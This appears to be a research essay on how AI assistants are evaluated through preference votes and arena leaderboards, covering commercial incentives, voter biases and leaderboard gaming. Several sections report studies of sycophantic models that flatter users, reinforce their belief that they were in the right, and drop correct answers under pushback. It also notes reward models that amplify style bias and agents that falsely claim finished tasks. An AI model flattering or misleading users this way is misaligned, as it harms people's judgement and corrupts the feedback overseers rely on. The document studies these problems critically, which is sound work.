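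Advertising gives AI companies another reason to want users who will never pay. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026 and shows them mainly to users of the free version and the low-cost Go plan, according to *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* (杨, 2026). OpenAI has said that it labels the ads, that they don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see private chats. By the end of August, the ad business had tens of thousands of advertisers and an annualized run rate (recent income scaled up to a full year) of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

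The annualized run rate for ChatGPT ads reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so the higher figure may not last. OpenAI expected total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026.

Advertising still brings OpenAI little per person. Its $2 billion a year comes to about $1.70 for each of 1.2 billion weekly users. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in about 140 times as much. The average includes subscribers who see no advertisements, so it understates the revenue from users who do see them. Even so, OpenAI for now has much more to gain from one lasting subscription than from a few more visits by a free user. That could change if advertising keeps growing at its recent pace.

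Advertising also makes some conversations more valuable to a company than others. Friar argued in January that relevant offers have real value when people are close to a decision, such as what to buy or where to go. An advertiser will presumably pay more to reach someone who is choosing accounting software than someone like Martin, who is trying to understand depreciation. A company that depends on advertising could put more work into shopping features than tutoring, even if it never lets an advertiser influence an answer.

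Existing customers have the most influence through business contracts, at least when the customers are large and free to leave. Lorica notes that many of Anthropic's large customers can reduce their spending without waiting for a long contract to expire, and that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Anthropic can't count on customers staying with an old model out of habit. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects the slowdown with users' dislike of several Claude models and an impressive rival from OpenAI, though he also mentions claims that demand is weak at that time of year. If he is right about users' dislike of the models, it affected Anthropic's revenue within months.

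But even for businesses, spending is an imperfect guide to benefit. Usage-based pricing generally charges for the computing a customer uses, so an agent that fails twice before succeeding costs more than one that succeeds on the first try. Friar wrote that spending by OpenAI's developer and business customers grows "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered", but she listed pricing by outcome among the models that might come later. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant described a client who had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, an accident that would have raised Anthropic's net revenue retention.

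A good result can also lead a customer to spend less. If lower prices cut a customer's cost per task by 40%, the customer has to run 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much as before. Software teams may well do so, because cheaper code gives them a reason to build more. Lorica doubts that the same holds for processing insurance claims or reviewing contracts, where faster work may just leave less to do. An insurer that clears its backlog and then spends less would lower net revenue retention, even though the product did what the insurer wanted.

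The people who approve these contracts often don't use the assistant. A finance director can see the bill and the number of claims processed, but may not notice that junior staff are no longer learning to assess claims themselves. The employer could renew the contract every year and spend more on it while its employees' skills declined.

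## Checking preference votes for first-impression bias

OpenAI's code red made "user signals", including people's choices between pairs of answers, central to its work on ChatGPT. But people vote before using either answer, so their votes can be subject to first-impression bias, which means favouring qualities that are obvious immediately over those that become clear only with use. An evaluator who finds this bias in a set of votes can correct for some of it or give the votes less weight.

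### What a voter can judge on reading

When Martin, the bookkeeping student, chose between two explanations of depreciation, he could tell how long and friendly each one was, how it was laid out, how quickly it appeared and whether it addressed his question.

| Request | What a voter can judge at once | What shows later |
|---|---|---|
| Explain depreciation | Clarity, length, tone | Whether the student can do an exercise alone |
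| Write a program that sorts invoices | Layout, and whether it runs, if the voter tries it | Whether it still runs on next month's files |
| Advise me on a quarrel with my sister | Warmth, and whether the answer takes my side | Whether we are speaking again by the summer |
| When is my tax return due? | Speed and apparent confidence | Whether the date was right |

The line between the last two columns depends on the voter. An accountant would notice a wrong depreciation formula on reading it, and a programmer who runs the code before voting knows more than one who only looks at it. Anderson and colleagues accept that training on preferences works well when people can judge success immediately, such as when they check whether an answer followed instructions. They object to using the same method for advice whose results come later.

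Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe the French government arena they run, which had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. They warn that some visitors may not read both answers carefully and that a slow answer may lose votes regardless of its content. They also think that comparing two answers can miss factual completeness and long-term usefulness. They don't measure how often any of this happens.

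### Length and layout

People usually choose the longer of two answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges (models that compare answers in place of people), human voters picked the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons. The AI judges picked it in 64.9%, so replacing people with models would have slightly increased the bias toward longer answers.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's ratings of different answers to the same prompt, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. Answers that were one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. The same increase in relevance to the prompt was associated with a 3.69-point rise, and in coherence with a 1.58-point rise. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher. The researchers' survey of the qualities participants wanted from AI did not include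 length.

But longer answers often contain more, so these figures don't show that people reward length for its own sake. *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated answers at set levels of quality, and the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so a judge who looked only at length would have been right almost every time. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that raters preferred longer answers only until the answers began to repeat themselves. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest length bias in the preferences it analysed, and little influence from politeness or sentiment.

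A modest bias in the votes can become a large one in the assistant. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of 2,500 human choices from the data behind several reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, such as a list, jargon or flattery, and compared the choices of people and models. Models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. Averaged over five such features, answers with more of the feature tended to get slightly fewer human votes (a correlation of −0.12) but clearly higher scores from a reward model (+0.36). An evaluator who finds only a slight bias in the votes therefore still has to check the reward model trained on them.

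### Whether the opening decides the vote

Termignon and colleagues also list prefix bias, which they describe as the outsized influence of an answer's early parts on people's preferences. The study they cite for it tested something else, though the bias sounds likely enough for a voter who skims.

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether adding a short statement such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the start of an answer changes a reward model's preference. One model, which the researchers trained on legal advice from Reddit, preferred an answer that began "I am a woman" to the same answer without those words about 99% of the time. It also preferred the "I am a woman" version to the "I am a man" version about 90% of the time. This is a serious fault in a reward model, but the study did not test human voters or ordinary opening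 sentences.

*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on openings. The researchers trained reward models on truncated answers from several preference datasets and tested the models on a standard benchmark. On one dataset, a model trained on the first 40% of each answer scored 76.35%, compared with 75.85% for a model trained on full answers. A model trained on only the first quarter scored 69.92%. On a dataset in which people both wrote and judged the answers, the scores were also close, at 69.89% for the first 40% and 70.08% for full answers.

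The first half of an answer therefore seems to hold most of what a model needs to learn which answers people prefer. But people may still be judging the whole answer, because an answer that starts well usually continues well. An evaluator could test this by swapping the opening sentences of two answers and checking whether the votes follow the openings or the rest. Without such an experiment, prefix bias in human voters is only a reasonable suspicion.

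### Agreement and approval

The experimental evidence is much stronger for sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people in the United States. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight exchanges with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's conduct as either justified or unjustified.

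The table gives the results of the live conversations, on scales that ran up to 7.

| Participants' answers after the conversation | Difference with the sycophantic version | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 (9% higher) | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Trust in the model's ability | +0.43 (8% higher) | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 (9% higher) | 0.22 to 0.68 |
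| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 (13% higher) | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 (25% higher) | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −0.49 (10% lower) | −0.75 to −0.22 |

The version published in Science (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, in which 801 people again considered imagined disputes. The sycophantic replies scored 0.90 points higher for quality, compared with 0.64 in the first experiment. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Those participants rated quality 0.64 points higher than participants who were told that an AI had written the reply. An evaluator should therefore hide the source of an answer, as arenas do.

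These experiments show that people rate agreement highly at the time, even when outsiders think those people are in the wrong. They provide less evidence about how people would rate an ordinary honest assistant, because they compared the sycophantic model with one that disapproved of the user. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have deserved the support. The researchers asked about future use straight after the conversation and did not observe whether anyone came back.

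Naveed and Fain (2026) did include an ordinary assistant in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and the "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. They randomly assigned each of 200 people to one version and had them discuss three policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

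On five-point scales, participants gave the objective version lower average ratings than the ordinary one for satisfaction (3.76 versus 4.41) and trust (3.73 versus 4.26). They also found it less respectful than any other version. In separate tests, however, the objective version was the most reliable. After a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, it was still right on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

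A company that chose by satisfaction would have ranked the most reliable version last. Participants rated the ordinary version and the strongly sycophantic one about equally. With roughly 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference in ratings, but the difference in reliability was very large.

The policy questions had no agreed answers, so none of the participants knowingly preferred a wrong one. Naveed and Fain also can't say whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. In a second experiment, 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Their emails improved whichever version they used, and an AI grader found no clear difference in final quality. For a fairly easy task like this one, a company could choose the version people like without a measurable loss in quality.

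### Ratings before and after people act

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could leave a person with false beliefs, replace their own moral judgements, or lead them to act in ways that don't fit their values. They call this disempowerment potential. Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts them at about one conversation in 1,300 for false beliefs and one in 6,000 for actions.

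The researchers applied the same analysis to conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. This is partly because many users asked Claude to judge a partner or write a message they could send word for word, and Claude did.

Approval fell below the baseline in conversations with signs that the user had acted on Claude's suggestions or adopted its moral judgements. Some users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. One wrote, "I should have listened to my intuition". But people who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. A later rating corrects a first impression only if the person has found out that something went wrong.

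Of this evidence, the fall in approval comes closest to showing first-impression bias directly. But the ratings from before and after people acted come from different conversations, and Sharma and colleagues didn't follow the same people across them. Someone whose message was well received also has less reason to return and report it, so failures are probably overrepresented in the later conversations. A direct test would ask people to vote, let them use the answer they chose, and then ask them to vote again. There is little direct evidence on first impressions, and the case against relying on votes rests mainly on related biases towards length, layout and agreement.

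### When votes track quality

For many tasks, the qualities people like when they read an answer also make it a good answer. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) examined how scores for particular qualities related to about 5,000 human choices between long answers. Coherence and completeness predicted the choices best, and factual accuracy had a moderate influence. Those priorities are sensible for many tasks, although a user filing a tax return would presumably want accuracy to come first.

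In *JudgmentBench*, people picked the better answer 66.9% of the time. One such vote is weak evidence, but if 25 voters each have a two-thirds chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 96% of the time. If most voters instead fall for the same confidently stated error, collecting more votes makes the wrong result look more certain.

Tone can also affect how much an answer helps. A student may stop reading an explanation they find discouraging, and someone may ignore good advice that feels insulting. In the four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues, immediate ratings of helpfulness moved in the same direction as emotional health. So an evaluator shouldn't count every vote for a kinder answer as a mistake. A vote is a mistake if the kinder answer is wrong and the plainer one is right, and an evaluator can test for that.

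### Checks on order, length and style

The easiest check is whether the order of the answers affects the votes. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) favoured the second answer by a margin of 5.1%, possibly because they had read it more recently, or because stronger models had supplied more of the second answers. Showing each pair in random order stops any order bias from favouring one model, but it doesn't reduce biases that come from the answers themselves.

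Next, an evaluator can check how much of a model's lead is associated with longer answers. Suppose model A wins 560 of 1,000 votes against model B. A won 441 of the 700 comparisons in which its answer was longer (63%) and 119 of the 300 in which it was shorter (about 40%). Giving the two situations equal weight lowers A's win rate from 56% to about 51%, which removes most of its lead. A regression can adjust for length, headings, lists and other features at the same time, as some public leaderboards do.

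This calculation treats useful content the same as padding. If A's answers are longer because they include a worked example, the adjustment removes a real advantage. In *JudgmentBench*, where the better answer was nearly always the longer one, the adjustment could have removed almost all of the difference in quality. The researchers tried generating versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the better ones, but acknowledge that this may change quality as well as length. An adjustment also corrects only for features that someone has measured, and flattery is much harder to measure than the number of headings.

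### Planting pleasing but wrong answers

An evaluator can test for one cause at a time by rewriting answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested style this way, with three people judging each pair. To test the effect of errors, an evaluator can write a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, each in a plain and a polished version. Some voters then compare the polished correct answer with the plain incorrect one, and others compare the plain correct answer with the polished incorrect one.

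Suppose voters choose the correct answer 85% of the time when it is the more polished one, but only 55% of the time when the wrong answer is more polished. The change in polish has lowered the correct answer's share by 30 percentage points, and 45% of voters have picked an answer that the evaluator knows is wrong. Voters shouldn't be told that the test is about errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that when raters had first checked answers for particular errors, their overall scores followed those errors more closely. A warning would make voters seem more careful than they normally are.

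Planted answers reveal only the kinds of error the evaluator thought of, and they are of little use for questions without a known right answer. The results also depend on who votes. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added flattery to answers, people chose the flattering version only about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. But those people were reading replies to opinions the researchers had generated, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants were hearing about their own conduct and rated agreement more highly. A panel of hired raters could therefore approve a flattering assistant because the flattery isn't aimed at them.

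### Comparing votes with expert grades

An evaluator can also give a random sample of the answers to experts, who grade them without knowing which model wrote them or how people voted. The experts need time to look up facts and run code, or their grades will be first impressions too. The evaluator should report the agreement between votes and expert grades separately for each kind of task, because it might be close for summaries and poor for medical questions, and a single average would hide the difference.

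Voters aren't always wrong when experts disagree with them. An accountant might prefer an explanation of depreciation that covers every exception, while Martin needs one he can follow. Agreement between experts and voters also doesn't prove that an answer helped. An expert who reads advice about a marriage knows no more than the voter about what happened after the conversation, so the two could share a mistaken impression.

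### Splitting votes by experience

As a last check, an evaluator can show the same pairs of answers to people in their first week of using AI and to people who have used it for a year or more. If 60% of the newcomers prefer model A and only 48% of the experienced users do, the overall winner depends on how many of each group voted. Both groups need to see the same pairs because experienced users probably ask different questions, which could produce a gap by itself.

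A company can run this check with its own account records. The French arena can't, because it doesn't require accounts or collect information about its visitors, though Termignon and colleagues are considering an optional question about familiarity with AI. The check may also find a smaller effect than expected. Cheng and colleagues found no clear sign that how often or how widely participants used AI changed how much sycophancy raised their ratings, so experience with AI may not make people much less likely to favor answers that agree with them.

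If the two groups vote differently, the evaluator still has to work out why. People who have used an assistant for a year may have stayed because they liked its style from the beginning, while those who disliked it have left and don't vote. If the groups agree, they may share the same bias.

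## Reading an arena ranking

The arena that OpenAI named in its code red memo began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It has since become a company and changed its name from Chatbot Arena to LMArena and then to Arena. In June 2026, Arena said it had more than 10 million monthly users, who had cast over 82 million votes. Users can vote for either of the two anonymous answers, for a tie, or for "both are bad".

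### What a lead in points means

Arena calculates its Bradley–Terry ratings by adjusting every model's score until the results that the scores predict fit the actual wins and losses as closely as possible. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, the share of decisive votes (votes that pick one of the two answers) that model A should win against model B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where *D* is A's rating minus B's. With a lead of 50 points, 10^(−50/400) is about 0.75, so A should win 1/1.75 of the decisive votes, or about 57%.

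| Lead in points | Expected share of decisive votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Some versions of the calculation count each tie as half a win for both models, so the 57% is then an average score. If 360 of 1,000 votes were ties, a model with a 50-point lead would win about 391 votes and lose about 249.

Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every model's rating wouldn't change the predicted win rates, so a rating of 1,500 doesn't stand for any particular level of quality. If every model became more or less useful by the same amount, the ratings might not change.

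The gaps at the top are small. In the week of 16–22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), and the models tied for 18th had 1,490. That gap implies a win rate for the leader of only about 55% of decisive votes against them. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh with 1,503 points, the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena had first listed in February. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth. Before looking at a model's rank, an evaluator should read the "rank spread" that Arena now publishes beside it, which gives the best and worst positions the model could hold once sampling error is taken into account.

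A single rating also averages over different tasks. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed 241,768 battles from mid-2024 and mid-2025. Voters tended to prefer linguistically complex answers for mathematics and coding, but simpler ones for most requests for practical guidance. A company whose customers mostly want help writing letters could serve them poorly by choosing the top-ranked model.

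### Who votes, and on what

Anyone can vote on Arena, and its *FAQ* lists AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and "everyday users". Caoui describes the voters as technically engaged early adopters, who may notice small differences that most people miss. About 21% of the English prompts in his data concerned mathematics or coding. The equivalent share among ChatGPT users fell from 12% to about 5% between 2024 and 2025.

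The conversations averaged 1.31 turns, so at least two-thirds of the battles consisted of a single exchange. Arena reveals the models' names once the visitor votes, and only votes cast before that count towards the ranking. If Martin, the bookkeeping student, discovered a week later that the explanation he chose was wrong, his vote would still count.

An arena vote resembles a new customer's first few minutes with an assistant. The voter doesn't know which model is answering and usually has no history with it. The vote therefore leaves out much of what an established user values, such as the assistant's memory of her projects.

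Arena has added some votes from longer conversations. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of the sessions in which people chat with a single model into battles, and in May it began to count the votes from them. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these battles involve longer and harder prompts. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena estimates both advantages and removes them from the ratings. Removing them makes sense for a general ranking, but continuity with an earlier conversation may be part of what a company's existing users want.

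### The best of 27 versions

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that a few large companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site and published only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than they expected.

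Publishing only the best score from several versions of a model inflates that score, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions all have a true rating of 1,500, and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 measurements will typically be about 1,520, two standard deviations above the true rating. A company that publishes only that measurement will seem about 20 points better than an equally good rival that was tested once. In the November 2026 ranking, 20 extra points would have moved the seventh-placed model up to second.

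An error of 10 points is realistic for a short test. When a model faces evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already well known, the standard error of its rating is roughly 347/√*n* points after *n* decisive votes, or about 10 points after 1,200 votes. Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require at least 1,000 votes before a model gets a rating.

LMArena disputed the size of the effect. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the top score by about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, objected that this result depended entirely on the spread of scores the researchers had assumed. To gain 100 points from 20 equally good versions, the error in each score would have to be about 54 points, far more than chance would produce after a thousand votes. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*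 estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That figure is plausible, since the rough formula above gives about 14 points for 50 versions with 3,000 decisive votes each.

LMArena also argued that new votes soon remove the inflation. If the chosen version keeps its 1,200 lucky votes and collects another 1,200, the expected excess falls from 20 points to 10. After 10,800 new votes in total, it is 2.

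But new votes don't remove real differences in how much voters like each version. If one of the 27 versions wins because it uses more headings and praises every question, the next group of visitors will probably like it for the same reasons. LMArena says that helping companies find their best models is good. It is good for users if their needs match what arena voters like on first reading. If they don't match, private testing is an efficient way to find the version that makes the best first impression.

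### Unequal access to the votes

Testing also gives a company data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%.

LMArena accused Singh and colleagues of undercounting open models, whose share it put at 40.9%. But they had counted models whose makers also publish the training code separately, at 8.9%. Adding that to their 29.7% gives 38.6%, so most of the disagreement was over which models to call open.

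Singh and colleagues tested whether arena data helps by varying its share of a model's training data. When they raised the share from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard consists of 500 fixed prompts and that an AI model judges the answers, so the result doesn't show how far an arena rating would rise. It does suggest that a company can make its model much better at answering the kind of question arena visitors ask by training on their conversations. Whether other users would benefit depends on how similar their questions are to those of arena visitors.

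Singh and colleagues also called the private testing undisclosed. LMArena pointed to a policy it published in March 2024. In that policy, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, mentioned bringing companies' latest models to visitors for "preview testing". So the practice was public, but someone looking at a score would not have known how many versions the company had tried.

### The Llama 4 mismatch

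When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its arena score came from a different version from the one people could download. Meta had customised the scored version, which had "Experimental" in its name, to appeal to human voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that the company's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". The arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten its policy.

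Anyone who picked Llama 4 because of its ranking got a different model from the one voters had rated. Accurate voting could not have prevented this. An evaluator should check that the name, version and settings on the leaderboard match the product a customer would use, including any instructions the company adds that users don't see.

### Arena's rules and business in late 2026

Arena now requires a company that wants a score at launch to confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release, and removes the model if the two differ. The site has kept a public list of retired models since June 2025, under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. In September 2025 it began to label a score "preliminary" if the votes came from anonymous testing before release. The label stays until the public version has collected enough new votes, which corrects for most of the luck in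 a score chosen as the best of many.

Singh and colleagues' two main recommendations were that Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to a fixed number of private versions, such as three at a time. Arena's rules still allow multiple versions, as far as its capacity permits, and it still gives results for unreleased models only to the company that made them. At least 20% of battles must be between two publicly available models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one. Visitors who come to compare assistants therefore also do a good deal of product testing for the companies.

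Some of the AI companies that Arena ranks are also its customers. Arena sells an evaluation service to AI developers and other businesses, which had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena presents itself as a neutral third party and has published its ranking code and part of its data so that outsiders can check the results. Income from the companies it ranks gives Arena a reason to keep them happy, but it is not evidence that any customer has received a better rating.

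### Style control and newer rankings

Because voters favour certain styles, Arena offers ratings with style control. This adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for visible features of the answers. With answer length as the only feature, *D* becomes

*D* + *b* × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer),

where *b* is the number of points that each extra unit of length is worth. The calculation estimates *b* from the votes at the same time as the ratings. Suppose model A leads B by 50 points without the adjustment, but its answers are usually longer, and the extra length is worth 30 points. Its style-controlled lead is 20 points, so it should win 53% of decisive votes when the two answers are equally long.

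The style of answers changes quickly enough to make some adjustment for it worthwhile. In Caoui's data, the average answer had about 6 passages of bold text in mid-2024 and 18 a year later, and answers doubled in length. The right adjustment also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena went back to unadjusted ratings for its search ranking because it had noticed that style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat.

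In July 2026 Arena acknowledged that checking facts by hand is slow, so votes may not always reflect accuracy. It introduced a ranking, off by default, that combines votes with an assessment of whether an answer's claims are correct. Later that month, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced AutoEvals, which rank models using scores from reward models built from past votes. AutoEvals can rate a new model without waiting for visitors to vote, but they are likely to repeat past voters' mistakes.

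The ranking for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, uses people's behavior as well as their votes. Since June 2026 it has included signals such as whether someone downloads the finished file, expresses disapproval or asks the model to try again. Downloading a file is better evidence of usefulness than liking the look of an answer. One signal, however, originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user had corrected it, so a model that got everything right the first time got no credit, while one that made many mistakes had many chances to pass. Arena changed the calculation in September.

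In October it added an Alignment Index, which covers unauthorised actions, misattributed facts or statements, and false claims to have finished a task. But even the new rankings draw on what happens during a session on the site, so they can miss a serious error that someone finds in a downloaded spreadsheet days later.

### When voters become harder to please

Ratings are relative, so they may not show a change in voters' standards that affects every model equally. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for such a change in the arena's voting records. They wanted to know whether people who complain that an assistant has got worse are noticing a change in the product or have come to expect more.

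The "both are bad" button made it possible to separate which answer a voter prefers from whether the voter finds either one acceptable. In the researchers' model, a voter has a minimum standard and rejects both answers if even the better one falls below it. Otherwise, the voter picks the better one.

Chen and colleagues used votes from 1 May 2023 to 14 August 2024 and kept only battles between two models that were not supposed to change. These were either dated versions that the vendor had promised not to change, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0613, or models whose makers had published fixed weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers excluded names such as gemini-pro, which could refer to different models at different times. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

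They then estimated

chance of "both are bad" = *a* + *b* × months since May 2023,

with a separate value of *a* for each pair of models. That value absorbs how good or bad the two models are, so *b* reflects only how verdicts on the same pair changed. Suppose voters reject both answers from a weak pair 30% of the time in one month and 32% the next, while rejections of a strong pair go from 10% to 12%. The trend is 2 points a month. If the arena then shows the strong pair more often, overall rejections may fall, but the estimated trend stays at 2 points.

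The table shows the average monthly change for the same pairs, in percentage points.

| Outcome | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

On average, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad", so an increase of 1.71 percentage points a month is large. Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters who did choose an answer picked the stronger model's as often in August 2024 as in January.

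The evidence for a stable ranking is weaker for 2023. The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell during the first months, when there were few votes and few models, and did not settle until late in the year. The long-term trend in rejections also combines many overlapping pairs of models, and half of the votes were on pairs that the arena had tested for about two months or less. Among the few pairs that lasted at least six months, rejections rose more slowly, by 1.10 points a month.

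### Ruling out harder questions and a changed website

People might have rejected more answers because they had started asking harder questions. Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompt's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven labels for difficulty, such as whether the prompt needed specialist knowledge. After these adjustments, the trend barely changed, at 1.63 points a month. It was 1.30 points a month for easy English questions with a single exchange, which had the least room to become harder. The records contain no text, so the researchers couldn't compare votes on exactly the same question.

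A vendor can also alter a supposedly fixed model, for example by giving it new hidden instructions. Such changes often affect the length of a model's answers, so the researchers looked for models whose answer length had stayed steady. Of the 40 they checked, 8 passed their strict test. On pairs of those models, rejections still rose by 1.16 points a month.

The arena's operators changed the voting page's code 56 times during the period, and a more prominent button could attract more clicks. To remove any sudden jump caused by a redesign, Chen and colleagues measured the trend separately within each interval between changes. The trend was 1.03 points a month when they used all 56 changes and 2.61 when they used only the 11 largest. The estimate depends on how they divide the period, but it was positive in all 28 versions of the analysis and statistically significant in all but one.

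### Experienced voters and newcomers

A growing share of demanding visitors could produce the same trend without anyone's standards changing. To test this, the researchers followed 24,508 voters over at least a month and compared each voter's later votes with their earlier ones. Rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though this estimate uses only 11,642 votes and is less precise.

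Newcomers had also become harder to please, presumably because they had used better AI elsewhere. For each month later that someone arrived, their first recorded vote on a given pair of models was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". Within the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than people with fewer votes. A company with many long-standing users could therefore get lower satisfaction scores than a rival with many newcomers, even if their products were equally good.

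The "same voter" in these results means the same network address, which several people in an office may share. A person may also vote from more than one address. The records don't show which other AI systems people had used, and the models on the site improved so steadily that the researchers can't separate the effect of better AI from anything else that grew over the same months. Voters may have raised their standards or become better at spotting faults they would always have disliked, and either change would make them harder to please.

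Voters' standards roughly kept pace with the technology until August 2024, when the data end. An average model from that month would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month of the data and 20.6% in the last. In Caoui's data, which cover English battles but don't hold the models fixed, that share fell from 18.8% in mid-2024 to 11.4% in mid-2025. Models may have improved faster than voters' standards rose that year, but the site and its visitors also changed.

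### A stable ranking with fewer acceptable answers

Suppose that out of 1,000 votes on two unchanged models, 440 go to the stronger one, 220 go to the weaker one, 190 are ties and 150 reject both. A year later, out of another 1,000 votes, 340 go to the stronger model, 170 go to the weaker one, 190 are ties and 300 reject both. Although rejections have doubled, the stronger model has won two-thirds of the votes that picked a winner both times, so a rating that uses only those votes would show the same 120-point lead.

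In their own ratings, Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. This keeps the order the same but shrinks the lead from 78 points to 60, so a reader might conclude that the weaker model was catching up. A company that wants to know whether experienced users still find its answers acceptable has to look at the "both are bad" votes directly.

A rise in rejections can make a model seem to have got worse when it hasn't changed. Of 18 unchanged models with enough votes to study separately, 17 had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. People had become less satisfied with the same models, so a product manager who saw such a rise might withdraw an update that had done no harm.

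### Re-anchoring with unchanged models

To tell the two apart, an evaluator can keep some unchanged reference models in the test and ask the same kinds of people to judge them over the same period:

adjusted change = change for the product − change for the reference models

If rejections of an assistant's answers rise from 12% to 18% while rejections of the reference models rise from 15% to 20%, the adjusted increase is 1 percentage point, not 6, because most of the increase comes from harsher judgement. If the reference models had stayed at 15%, the company would have good reason to look for a fault in its product.

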